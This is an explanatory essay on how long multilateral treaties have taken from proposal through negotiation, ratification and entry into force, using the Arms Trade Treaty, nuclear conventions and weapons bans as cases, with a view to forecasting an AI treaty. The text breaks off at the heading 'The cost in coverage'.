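# How long treaties take: the historical record of negotiation, ratification and entry into force, and its use in forecasting an AI treaty

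## What are the stages of treaty-making?

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. A multilateral treaty has three or more member states. Governments use such treaties to ban weapons, protect the ozone layer, share the sea and lower tariffs. Negotiators first have to agree on a text, and then enough governments have to accept that text as law. Forecasters have begun to use the time that past treaties took to estimate when states might conclude a binding agreement on artificial intelligence, and their estimates depend a good deal on which start and end dates they choose.

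Most of the rules behind those dates are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty about how states make treaties. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which sets common standards for international sales of tanks, warships, rifles and other conventional weapons, went through every stage, and its dates are unusually easy to follow.

### From proposal to adopted text

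Anybody can propose a treaty, and the Arms Trade Treaty was first proposed by private campaigners. Amnesty International's *Timeline of Arms Trade Treaty Campaign Landmarks* (2013) starts in 1993 and 1994, when four people from Amnesty and three small British organisations drafted a binding code on arms transfers with help from lawyers at Cambridge and Essex. Such a draft has no legal standing until governments take it up. In July 2006 seven governments, including Argentina, Japan and the United Kingdom, circulated a resolution on the subject at the UN General Assembly.

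The next stage is a mandate, the decision by which a body of states opens talks and sets their terms. States can grant it in steps. *Arms Trade Treaty*, a 2014 note by Peter Woolcott, who presided over the last round of talks on that treaty, describes an example. On 6 December 2006 the General Assembly asked the UN Secretary-General to find out whether governments thought a treaty feasible, and about 100 replied. A group of government experts met three times in 2008, and a working group open to all states met twice in 2009. The Assembly did not decide to call a negotiating conference until 2 December 2009. It set the conference for 2012 and told it to work by consensus. According to Amnesty International, the United States had made its support conditional on that rule.

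In the formal talks, government delegations negotiate a draft. The Arms Trade Treaty conference met for four weeks in July 2012, after four preparatory sessions. Its president presented a full draft on 26 July, one day before the conference ended, and several states, including the United States, Russia and China, asked for more time. The UN General Assembly called a second conference for 18 to 28 March 2013.

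Adoption is the formal act by which negotiators settle the final text. It does not bind states, except to the procedural clauses on matters such as how to join. Under the Vienna Convention, a conference adopts a treaty by two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. The arms trade conference had to reach consensus, so Iran, North Korea and Syria were able to block the text on 28 March 2013. The resolution that convened the conference required its president to report back to the General Assembly, which could decide by vote. On 2 April the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

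### From signature to legal force

Signature is a state's formal sign of support. A head of state, a head of government or a foreign minister can sign on their own authority; anyone else needs a document called full powers. The Arms Trade Treaty opened for signature on 3 June 2013, and 67 states signed that day. For nearly all multilateral treaties, signature does not make the state a member, but Article 18 of the Vienna Convention obliges a signatory not to do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it ratifies or makes clear that it will not join. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty in September 2013 and ended this obligation in July 2019 by writing to the UN that it did not intend to become a party and so had no obligations from its signature. The letter appears in the United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* status record.

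Ratification is the state's final consent to a treaty. The word covers two acts that are easy to confuse, as the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) points out. At home, a parliament or another body may have to approve the treaty, and often has to pass laws to carry it out. Internationally, the head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs a document of ratification, and the government gives it to the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty and records who has joined. Only this second act counts internationally. A state that never signed the treaty can join in one step, by accession, which has the same effect as ratification. China joined the Arms Trade Treaty this way in 2020.

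States generally have no deadline for ratifying a treaty. Iceland ratified the Arms Trade Treaty 29 days after signing it, while Vanuatu took 12 years. The treaty secretariat's *Treaty status* page lists 118 parties and another 25 signatories that have not ratified.

Entry into force is the date from which a treaty binds the states that have ratified it. Most treaties set a ratification threshold, which is the number of states, or the list of particular states, that must ratify first. If a treaty sets no threshold and the negotiators agree on no other rule, the Vienna Convention requires the consent of all the negotiating states. The Arms Trade Treaty was to enter into force 90 days after its 50th ratification. Eight states deposited their ratifications on 25 September 2014, which took the total from 45 to 53, and the treaty entered into force on 24 December. It binds each state that ratifies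 later 90 days after that state's own ratification.

States can shorten this process through provisional application, which means carrying out a treaty, or part of it, before it is in force for them. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention permits this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states otherwise agree, and a state can normally stop at any time by giving notice that it will not join. Article 23 of the Arms Trade Treaty lets a state declare that it will provisionally apply the treaty's two core articles, on forbidden transfers and on assessing the risks of an export. Twenty-two states did so. Spain made its declaration on the day the treaty opened for signature, ten months before it ratified. Most of the others waited until they ratified, so they gained only the last few months before the treaty entered into force.

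Provisional application can begin within months. The 1994 agreement that revised the seabed-mining part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea was dated 28 July and applied provisionally from 16 November, under four months later. States that had consented to its adoption in the General Assembly applied it automatically unless they opted out in writing. However, only about 3 per cent of registered treaties are subject to provisional application, according to material the United Nations Treaty Section supplied in 2022. Some constitutions rule it out, and Colombia and Costa Rica entered reservations to Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties for that reason.

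### Where the clock starts and stops

These stages can be used to measure negotiation time, which runs from some starting event to signature or adoption, and entry lag, which runs from signature, or from adoption if there is no signature date, to entry into force. Entry lag is easier to measure because a depositary records both dates. For the Arms Trade Treaty it was just under 19 months, from June 2013 to December 2014.

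Treaty negotiations have no natural starting date. Woolcott and Amnesty International give most of the possible starting dates for the arms trade talks. The Arms Control Association's *The Arms Trade Treaty At a Glance* adds October 1995, when Oscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica and Nobel Peace Prize winner, called on fellow laureates to promote an agreement.

| Starting event | Date | To adoption (2 April 2013) | To entry into force (24 December 2014) |
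|---|---|---|---|
| First campaign proposal | 1993–94 | 18–20 years | 20–22 years |
| Arias's call to fellow laureates | October 1995 | 17 years 6 months | 19 years 2 months |
| Launch of the worldwide Control Arms campaign | October 2003 | 9 years 6 months | 11 years 2 months |
| First General Assembly resolution | 6 December 2006 | 6 years 4 months | 8 years |
| Decision to call a negotiating conference | 2 December 2009 | 3 years 4 months | 5 years 1 month |
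| First negotiating conference | July 2012 | 9 months | 2 years 6 months |
| Final conference | 18 March 2013 | 15 days | 1 year 9 months |

The table's figures for this one treaty range from 15 days to 20 years, and all of them are correct. Insiders also disagree about when the process began. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee placed the initial discussions in 2000 to 2002 (openparliament.ca).

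The right row depends on the question. The December 2009 row shows how long diplomats need once they have a mandate. The top row is closer to showing how long an idea takes to become law when no government yet backs it, but campaigners and historians look for a treaty's origin after it has succeeded, and they can nearly always find an earlier one. The first resolution is a fair middle choice for comparing UN treaties, because it has an exact date and shows that governments, and not only campaigners, had taken up the idea.

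The time it took to make the Vienna Convention also depends on where the count starts. According to the International Law Commission's *Law of treaties*, the commission, a UN body of legal experts, chose the subject in 1949 and for years meant to write a general code. It decided on a convention in 1961 and finished its draft in 1966. The General Assembly called a conference that December. The delegates first met in March 1968 and adopted the text on 22 May 1969, 20 years after the commission chose the subject, eight years after it decided on a convention and 14 months after the conference opened.

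The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties needed 35 ratifications or accessions to enter into force. According to the United Nations' status record, it opened for signature on 23 May 1969 and entered into force on 27 January 1980, thirty days after Togo acceded. The gap between the two dates was 10 years and 8 months, nearly seven times as long as for the Arms Trade Treaty. The United States signed the convention in 1970 but has not ratified it.

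Negotiation time therefore cannot be used as an estimate of entry lag, and a forecast has to specify its end point as carefully as its start. A prediction that states will "have a treaty" by some year could mean adoption, signature or entry into force, and the Vienna Convention entered into force more than a decade after it was adopted.

### Talks that have not ended

Even with both dates fixed, a list of durations can mislead, because some talks are still going when the researcher stops counting. Statisticians call these cases censored, meaning that only a minimum duration is known. Treaties waiting for ratifications can be censored too. In 1986 a conference concluded a companion to the Vienna Convention for treaties that involve international organisations. It was still not in force when the United Nations published its *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties Handbook* (2003). A researcher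 measuring the time from conclusion to entry into force in 2003 could have recorded only "more than 16 years" for this treaty.

An invented example shows how censoring affects an average. Suppose states open five sets of talks. Four end in a treaty, after 2, 3, 5 and 8 years, and the fifth is still open after 10. The finished talks average 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5 years, but this figure leaves out the slowest case because it is slow. Counting the fifth at the 10 years it has already lasted raises the mean to 28 ÷ 5 = 5.6 years. This is a minimum, because the mean will rise with every year the fifth set continues. If it ended after 30 years, the mean would be 9.6.

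The median, the duration by which half the talks have ended, copes better. In order, the five durations are 2, 3, 5, 8 and something over 10. The middle one is 5, whatever happens to the last. (The finished talks alone would give a median of 4, so leaving out the open case distorts this figure as well.)

With more data, and with cases that drop out of view at different times, researchers get the same kind of median from the hazard, which is the chance that an event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. In the example, one of the five talks ends at year 2, one of the remaining four at year 3, and one of the remaining three at year 5. The share still going is therefore 4/5 after year 2, 4/5 × 3/4 = 3/5 after year 3, and 3/5 × 2/3 = 2/5 after year 5. The median is year 5, when the share first falls below half. The open case counts as one of the talks still going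 at each step, so researchers don't need to guess when it will end.

The hazard is also useful for forecasting talks that have already run longer than average. If the typical length is five years and talks have already run for six, the forecast should be based on how much longer other talks continued after reaching six years. In the example, only two talks lasted that long. One finished two years later, and the other has run for at least four more.

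Treaties whose talks began recently also tend to look quick, because slower talks that began at the same time have not yet produced a treaty. A list made in 2026 of treaties whose talks began in 2016 or later, for example, cannot include any that took longer than about ten years.

All of this assumes that the talks end in a treaty, and some never do. The League of Nations drafted a convention on the arms trade that states never adopted. In 1991 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council tried to agree on guidelines for their own arms sales, but serious disagreements had ended the effort by 1992. A record of concluded treaties would include the Arms Trade Treaty and its dates but omit both earlier attempts. Such a record can show how long successful attempts took, but not how likely an attempt is to succeed. That would require a count of every attempt, and a depositary has nothing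 to register when talks produce no text.

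## How long do negotiations usually last?

Completed multilateral treaties have usually taken two to nine years to negotiate. This range is rough because researchers have to work out each treaty's starting date themselves, and few have done so for more than one subject.

### Studies of many subjects at once

*International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (Gilligan and Simonelli, 2006) was among the first attempts to measure how long negotiations last. It records the length of the talks, who made the first proposal and how many states negotiated for each of 170 agreements. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) uses 168 agreements to test whether the length of talks is affected by the involvement of intergovernmental and nongovernmental organisations, the number of parties and how long the agreement was to last.

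Simonelli measures negotiations from the first written proposal to signature, but deciding what counts as a proposal takes judgement. By this measure, the Arms Trade Treaty took about 19 years if the campaigners' draft code counts, and seven if only the governments' first resolution does.

The range of two to nine years comes from *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (Guest, 2023), where it was a starting point for an AI forecast. Guest combined Simonelli's data with three sets of nuclear agreements, and 90 per cent of the combined distribution fell between 2.1 and 9.4 years. These limits are only a first guess, because some agreements appear in more than one set and the sets do not all measure negotiations from the same event.

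Simonelli's main finding is that when an intergovernmental organisation, such as a UN agency, made the first proposal for a treaty, talks were longer on security subjects and shorter on other subjects.

The result is only an association, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. On technical subjects, an organisation often has staff who can write a usable first draft. On security, powerful states tend to negotiate among themselves once they are ready, which leaves organisations to propose the subjects those states are not ready to negotiate. If that is right, the security talks that organisations start are slow because powerful states are not ready, rather than because an organisation was involved.

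### Agreements with an end date

Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) found the largest difference in speed, in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* In their random sample of agreements on different subjects, the bargaining phase was twice as long for agreements with no end date as for those that would last only for a limited time.

They had a theoretical reason to expect this, which goes back to the political scientist James Fearon. The longer an agreement will last, the more a state gains from good terms, so the longer it is worth holding out for them. Suppose that better terms would bring a state an extra 1 million a year, and that each year of delay costs it 5 million. In a three-year agreement the better terms are worth 3 million in total, so the state should settle. In a 20-year agreement they are worth 20 million, and the state could hold out for almost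 four years and still come out ahead. (The numbers are invented.)

It is less clear that the end date itself causes the speed. Sampling treaties at random guards against picking convenient cases, but governments chose which treaties got end dates. They may put them in agreements that are easy anyway, such as routine technical cooperation. The quick group also included agreements with no end-date clause that the researchers expected to be short-lived, and many of those were probably simple. The bias could also run the other way. If negotiators add end dates to rescue talks that are going badly, the quick group includes some difficult cases, and the true effect is larger than the measured one.

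Whether end dates themselves shorten negotiations matters more to diplomats than to forecasters. Bearce and colleagues suggest that negotiators can include an end date when they would rather have a quick agreement than a durable one, but this works only if the end date saves time. Forecasters can use the link between end dates and shorter negotiations either way, as long as the new treaty resembles those in the sample.

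### Why bargaining takes time

According to *Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich 2016), Fearon's theory has two main parts. States arrive with different ideas of the best agreement, and they differ in how readily they make concessions. A state that is comfortable without a treaty has little reason to hurry. In bargaining experiments, formal deadlines brought positions together faster, but in real talks they do not guarantee agreement. The arms trade conference of July 2012 reached its deadline without a treaty.

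*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show how holding out can delay a deal that everybody wants. In the model, a group divides a fixed gain, which loses value with every failed session. Before each session, every party can declare a minimum share below which it will reject any offer. A government might do this by announcing its position publicly, which would make backing down embarrassing. Each declaration holds only with some probability, because events sometimes give the party an excuse to back down. One party, picked at random, then proposes a division, and its own declaration lapses.

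In an invented example that follows these rules, three states are dividing a gain of 100, all three must agree, and the gain shrinks by 10 per cent with each failed session. Each state declares that it will reject anything below 40, and each declaration holds with probability 0.6. If both other states' declarations hold, those states need 80 between them, which leaves the proposer 20. The proposer does better to wait, because its average share from another session is worth about 28 today. The session therefore fails with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, although all three states would gain from settling immediately.

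Now suppose two votes out of three are enough. The proposer can give one partner 40, keep 60 and settle immediately. A state that demands too much is likely to be left out of the deal, so the states compete to be included by asking for less.

Miettinen and Vanberg proved this in general. Under unanimity there is always an equilibrium with delay, and the delay gets worse as the number of parties grows. If agreement requires fewer than all the parties, even all but one, no stationary equilibrium has any delay. (In a stationary equilibrium, the parties' strategies do not depend on what happened in earlier sessions.) Unanimity is also more harmful when the gaps between sessions are long, because each failed session then delays agreement longer.

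The end of the arms trade talks fits this well, since three states blocked the text under consensus and the General Assembly adopted it by vote within days. The vote settled the matter only because the treaty was useful without those three states. A majority can adopt a text but cannot make the outvoted states ratify it, so a government whose participation is essential to a treaty can hold out under any voting rule.

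The model also leaves out some reasons to go slowly. Miettinen and Vanberg assume that an immediate agreement is best and set aside the harm a majority can do to those it outvotes. They point to other theoretical work in which majority rule produces deals too early, because a proposer prefers to buy enough votes now rather than wait for a larger gain.

Häge's computer simulation in *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union* gives partly different results. The simulated negotiators represent EU governments, which pass laws in the Council. They join larger groups with similar views so that they can block decisions, and they change position more readily when they are impatient or fear losing a vote. Talks lasted longer when there were more negotiators or when they were more patient. Differences between their preferences had only a marginal effect.

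Studies of actual EU lawmaking contradict the simulation's result on preferences. Häge reports that they consistently find that laws take longer when governments want different things, and that majority voting shortens the process. But Lechner and Wüthrich found in 198 sets of trade talks that a gap between starting positions affected whether countries opened talks but did not affect how long the talks took. The two findings may be compatible, because EU governments have to deal with the proposals put before them, while trade negotiators can avoid partners whose demands are too far from their own. The hardest pairings would then never enter the trade data.

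The evidence on group size is more consistent. Larger groups take longer in both models, and Moser and Rose's *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* found the same for 88 regional trade agreements. EU laws bind governments that vote against them, though, so the finding on majority voting may not apply to treaties.

### The nuclear accident conventions of 1986

In 1986 a large group working by consensus produced two treaties within months. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April, the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided on 21 May to convene government experts. Experts from 62 countries met from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on two drafts, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). One required states to give early notice of nuclear accidents, and the other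 dealt with emergency assistance. The IAEA's General Conference adopted both on 26 September, five months after the accident and just over four months after the board's decision.

The experts could draw on earlier work, which Watanabe traces in *Multilateral conventions*. Four Nordic countries signed an assistance agreement with the IAEA in 1963, and the agency circulated model agreements in 1967. In 1984 and 1985 it issued guidelines on mutual assistance and on reporting accidents across borders. The American expert at the 1986 meeting recalled that the United States had put forward a proposal in 1981, but that other governments had not been ready for a convention until the few months before the meeting. If the 1981 proposal is counted as the first written one, the negotiations would have lasted about five years by Simonelli's measure, which is an ordinary length.

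The duties were also light. A state must report an accident that could send significant radiation across a border, and must supply the information needed to limit the harm. Under the assistance convention, each state decides whether to request, offer or accept help. The texts created no automatic costs for governments, as the Brazilian expert noted with satisfaction, and states could opt out of the procedures for settling disputes. The texts also left out several subjects, including liability and compensation, which Austria wanted covered. Its expert called the compromise "comparatively low level". Switzerland, Portugal and Canada complained that the texts did not define "radiological safety significance", the phrase that determines when a state must report.

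The hardest question was whether to include accidents with nuclear weapons. Many governments wanted the notification convention to cover every nuclear accident. Until the day before the meeting ended, the American expert had instructions to oppose even an implicit mention of weapons. Iran's expert had threatened to block consensus unless the coverage was widened. On the last day they accepted a new article under which states "may" report other accidents, and several nuclear powers announced that they would do so. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, publicly declared demands like these cause delay. Here both sides backed down before the session closed, with the public waiting for a result and ministers due to meet in September.

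Working through the IAEA also saved time, because it already had a board that could order talks, a secretariat that had worked on the subject for years, and a General Conference that could adopt the result. The arms trade campaigners, by contrast, needed three years after the first General Assembly resolution to get a decision to hold a conference.

A host organisation does not by itself make a treaty quick, as an earlier IAEA convention shows. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material requires states to guard nuclear shipments to an agreed standard and to punish theft as a serious crime. According to Watanabe, a conference of the parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty raised the possibility of such a convention in 1975. States adopted it in 1979, and it entered into force only in February 1987. The IAEA hosted these talks too, but the convention imposed heavier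 duties and the talks did not follow a disaster like Chernobyl. With so few cases, it is impossible to say how much of the difference each factor explains.

The drafters of the 1986 conventions also made entry into force easy. Each convention would enter into force 30 days after three states consented to be bound, which they could do by signature alone. The notification convention entered into force on 27 October 1986, a month after it opened for signature, and the assistance convention on 26 February 1987. Several states declared when they signed that they would apply the conventions provisionally, according to the IAEA's *Arrangements for Provisional Implementation of the Conventions Adopted at the Special Session* (1986). The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* page now lists 136 parties.

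Chernobyl therefore gives a realistic minimum of a few months after a shock for a treaty when drafts exist and states have to give up little. It is weak evidence that a shock would produce a demanding treaty as quickly. The subjects that the 1986 negotiators dropped remained difficult, and in March 1987 an IAEA committee still regarded a global convention on state liability for nuclear damage as a longer-term possibility.

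### The talks missing from the data

The main flaw in the general studies is that they time only the talks that ended in agreement. Konken and Lee (2021), in *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?*, found that about a third of American and Canadian attempts at investment treaties failed, as did half of their attempts at trade agreements. The failed talks lasted 1,137 months in total. Guest looked hard for a dataset on the share of all proposed agreements that states conclude, and was more than 90 per cent confident that no good one existed.

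Leaving out failed talks could distort the findings as well as the averages. If talks on agreements with no end date collapse more often than talks on temporary ones, the open-ended agreements in Bearce and colleagues' sample would be the easier cases, and the real difference in difficulty would be larger than the measured doubling of bargaining time implies. Simonelli's result on security may have a similar problem. An intergovernmental organisation may keep a subject on its agenda for years after governments acting alone would have given up. Its successful talks would then be longer on average partly because fewer of its talks fail, and a government that cared mostly about eventually getting a treaty might prefer the slower route.

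## How long did the multilateral weapons treaties take?

Eight of the best-known multilateral weapons treaties took a median of five years from first proposal to signature. Six of them fall within the rough range of two to nine years that Guest derived for treaties in general. The exceptions are the ban on landmines, which took 14 months, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took 23 years.

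The table dates the first proposal to when a government first proposed the kind of treaty that states eventually concluded. Formal talks start when a negotiating conference opens or, if a standing committee did the work, when the committee receives a draft or sets up a working group. Both dates involve some judgement. The treaties' depositaries record the other dates. The depositaries are the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union (now Russia) for the first four treaties, and the UN Secretary-General for the others. Brackets give the time from proposal to signature, then the entry lag.

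| Treaty | First proposal | Formal talks begin | Opened for signature | Ratification threshold | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | May 1955 | October 1958 | 5 August 1963 (8 years 3 months) | 3 named states | 10 October 1963 (2 months) |
| Outer Space Treaty | September 1960 | June 1966 | 27 January 1967 (6 years 4 months) | 5, including the 3 depositaries | 10 October 1967 (8 months) |
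| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1959 | August 1965 | 1 July 1968 (about 9 years) | 43, including the 3 depositaries | 5 March 1970 (1 year 8 months) |
| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 | July 1969 | 10 April 1972 (3 years 8 months) | 22, including the 3 depositaries | 26 March 1975 (2 years 11 months) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | September 1969 | March 1980 | 13 January 1993 (23 years 4 months) | 65 | 29 April 1997 (4 years 3 months) |
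| Mine Ban Convention | October 1996 | September 1997 | 3 December 1997 (1 year 2 months) | 40 | 1 March 1999 (1 year 3 months) |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | November 2006 | May 2008 | 3 December 2008 (2 years) | 30 | 1 August 2010 (1 year 8 months) |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | December 2014 | March 2017 | 20 September 2017 (2 years 9 months) | 50 | 22 January 2021 (3 years 4 months) |

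### The partial test ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The U.S. Department of State's history of the talks, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, dates the first proposal to 10 May 1955, when the Soviet Union included an end to testing in a much wider disarmament plan. Until January 1959, the United States and Britain insisted that a test ban had to come with other arms control measures.

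By then the main dispute was about inspection. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so American and British negotiators wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three visits a year. The United States eventually lowered its demand to seven, which the Soviet Union refused. The two sides also disagreed about how large an area inspectors could search, who would serve on the teams and who would run the monitoring posts. Three years of almost continuous talks in Geneva ended in January 1962 without a treaty, and a new committee of 18 countries got stuck on the same questions.

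In July 1963 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union left underground tests out of their proposed test ban. Their negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and had a text ten days later. Both sides could already detect tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, so neither had to admit inspectors.

In 1962 the United States and Britain had offered a treaty that left out underground tests, but the Soviet Union had rejected it. At the end of May 1963, according to an article published by the IAEA, 34 American senators proposed making the offer again, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called for such a treaty on 2 July. Dropping the hardest subject made a quick treaty possible, but the timing depended on Khrushchev's change of mind, which historians usually connect with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and the Soviet quarrel with China. According to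 the U.S. Department of State, the earlier talks had also clarified each side's views and greatly reduced the areas of disagreement, so ten days is a poor guide to how long a test ban would take to negotiate from scratch.

The treaty could enter into force once the three governments that had written it ratified it. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 after almost three weeks of debate, and all three governments deposited their ratifications on 10 October, 66 days after signing.

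The compromise allowed nuclear testing to continue underground for three more decades, as the Arms Control Association points out. States did not adopt a ban on all tests until 1996, and it is still not in force. France and China did not sign the partial ban, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

### Treaties that waited for the superpowers

The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit and reserves the moon for peaceful purposes. Most of the six years it took passed before negotiations on a text began. President Eisenhower proposed rules for space at the United Nations in 1960, but the Soviet Union would agree to limit space to peaceful uses only if the United States gave up certain missile bases abroad. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, the Soviet position changed after the test ban.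 In October 1963 the General Assembly called on states to keep nuclear weapons out of space. The United States supported this without inspections because American officials thought their own tracking systems could detect a violation.

The United States and the Soviet Union both submitted draft treaties on 16 June 1966. The American draft covered only the moon and other celestial bodies, the Soviet one all of space, and the United States accepted the wider scope. The General Assembly approved the finished treaty on 19 December, six months after the drafts. By then both governments had said publicly that they did not want weapons in orbit, so they gave up little by agreeing to it.

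The NPT took longer because the United States and the Soviet Union, though both wanted it, disagreed about what counted as spreading nuclear weapons. The treaty allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them. Ireland led the early effort at the United Nations, and the General Assembly first formally took up the subject in 1959, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. The Assembly passed several more resolutions before 1967, but other states had no text to negotiate over until the two superpowers settled their disagreement.

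The main dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union was about West Germany. The United States was considering a nuclear fleet that several NATO countries, including West Germany, would own and crew together, and the Soviet Union wanted a treaty that would forbid it. They submitted competing drafts in August and September 1965. The fleet lost support in NATO, and by the end of 1966 American and Soviet diplomats had settled the basic wording in private. On 24 August 1967 they presented identical drafts to the Geneva committee, with the article on inspection left blank.

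Once they had a draft to amend, the other states changed a good deal of it in less than ten months. They obtained a stronger guarantee of access to peaceful nuclear technology and an article committing all members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. The superpowers had wanted a treaty of unlimited duration but had to accept 25 years, after which members would decide whether to extend it. Members made it permanent in 1995. The General Assembly approved the text on 12 June 1968.

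The negotiators saved time on inspection by leaving the details for later. Several West European countries already had a joint inspection body, Euratom, and did not want the IAEA to replace it. The final text (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) requires states without nuclear weapons to make inspection agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". Talks on these agreements had to begin within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, so the disagreement no longer held up signature.

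For the NPT, the first six years mostly reflect how long two governments took to begin serious talks with each other. The Centre for International Law's *1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* page lists 191 parties as of May 2026. France and China, which the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, joined only in 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined.

### Biological and chemical weapons

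Negotiators at first treated biological and chemical weapons as one subject. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of both in war, but it did not stop governments from making or storing them. In August 1968 Britain suggested dealing with biological weapons first. Armies had hardly used them and doubted their value, whereas several countries had large stocks of chemical weapons and planned for their use. The Soviet Union objected that a separate treaty would weaken the Geneva Protocol, and in September 1969 it proposed a single convention covering both.

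The argument ended after the United States and the Soviet Union each changed position. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons whether or not there was a treaty. In March 1971 the Soviet Union accepted a separate convention on biological weapons. The two governments presented identical drafts that August, and the General Assembly approved the text in December.

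The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto. The lack of inspections was a large part of why the talks were short, but it also made cheating easier. The Soviet Union, one of the depositaries, ran a big secret biological weapons programme after ratifying, as Russia's president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Governments later spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

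Members of the biological weapons convention promised to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, and those negotiations took another two decades. Chemical weapons were part of the superpowers' war plans, and some of their ingredients also have ordinary industrial uses, so a ban without inspection would have been easy to evade. The Geneva disarmament conference set up a working group in 1980. In 1984 the United States proposed short-notice inspections almost anywhere in a member's territory. The Soviet Union saw the proposal as a means of spying and accepted it only in August 1987, under Mikhail Gorbachev.

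Western governments then began to worry about their own secrets. By 1991 the United States itself was asking for limits on these "challenge" inspections. The final text allows any member to request one at any site in another member's territory, but lets the inspected state protect sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons.

The end of the Cold War removed other obstacles. The two superpowers agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped an American demand to keep a small reserve until every country with chemical weapons had joined. Iraq's chemical weapons, and the fear that it would use them in the Gulf War, made the subject more urgent. In January 1992 the Conference on Disarmament, as the Geneva body was by then called, told its negotiators to "continue and intensify, as a priority task" their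 work on the convention (*Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons*, 1992). They finished that August, and the conference adopted the text on 3 September.

The end of the Cold War explains only part of this. The Soviet concession on inspections came two years before the Berlin Wall fell, and drafting continued for five years after the concession. Still, it is hard to imagine either superpower destroying its stocks if their rivalry had continued as before.

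Slow talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention produced a demanding treaty with very wide membership. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes it as the most comprehensive disarmament treaty ever negotiated. It has 193 parties, according to the Arms Control Association. Israel has signed but not ratified, and only Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

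The entry lag was also the longest in the table. The convention needed 65 ratifications, but not from any particular state, so it could have entered into force without the two countries with the largest stocks. The United States ratified four days before the convention took effect, and Russia about six months after.

### Bans made without the main weapon holders

The three most recent treaties came from governments that had stopped waiting for the major military powers. The Mine Ban Convention was the model for the other two. In May 1996 a conference that worked by consensus tightened existing limits on anti-personnel mines but did not ban them. That October, at a meeting in Ottawa, Canada's foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy invited governments to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban.

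Austria wrote the draft of the Mine Ban Convention. Governments discussed it at a series of meetings, and 97 of the 154 that went to Brussels in June 1997 signed a declaration in support. Signing committed a government to a comprehensive ban, so the declaration separated supporters of a ban from other governments before negotiations began. The conference opened in Oslo on 1 September and adopted the convention on 18 September. Its rules allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, so no single country could block the text.

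The United States attended the Oslo talks and asked for changes that included an exception for mines in Korea and a long delay before some duties applied. The other delegations could refuse because they did not need American agreement to finish. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that they overwhelmingly rejected the last American proposals. In Miettinen and Vanberg's terms, the United States had no power to hold out. By contrast, a test-ban treaty without the Soviet Union would have been pointless for the United States.

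Norway followed the same plan for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In November 2006, after another consensus conference failed to agree to negotiate a ban, Norway announced it would start separate talks. Delegates adopted the convention in Dublin on 30 May 2008, after less than two weeks of final negotiations.

The nuclear ban grew out of the Humanitarian Initiative, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* page describes as a group of states without nuclear weapons. In December 2014 Austria pledged to work for a legal prohibition. Two years later the General Assembly voted to hold a conference, which met in March 2017 and again from 15 June to 7 July. With the nuclear-armed states absent, 122 states agreed in about four weeks of meetings to ban possessing, testing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons.

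These times are short partly because of the starting dates chosen. Each count begins when a group of willing states broke away from the existing talks, and by then they had already done much of the persuading. Campaigners launched an international movement against landmines in 1992, five years before the signing in Ottawa. Sweden and other governments proposed a ban on anti-personnel cluster weapons in 1974, 34 years before the cluster convention was signed. Costa Rica circulated a model treaty against nuclear weapons in 1997. If the table used these dates, only the landmine convention would still look quick. But the earlier dates overstate how long the newer treaties took, because the texts that states negotiated were different from the earlier proposals.

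Even willing states were sometimes slow to ratify. The Mine Ban Convention reached its threshold of 40 ratifications in September 1998, within ten months of opening for signature. The nuclear ban treaty took just over three years to collect the 50 it needed, and it took twice as long as the NPT to go from opening for signature to entry into force.

### The cost in coverage

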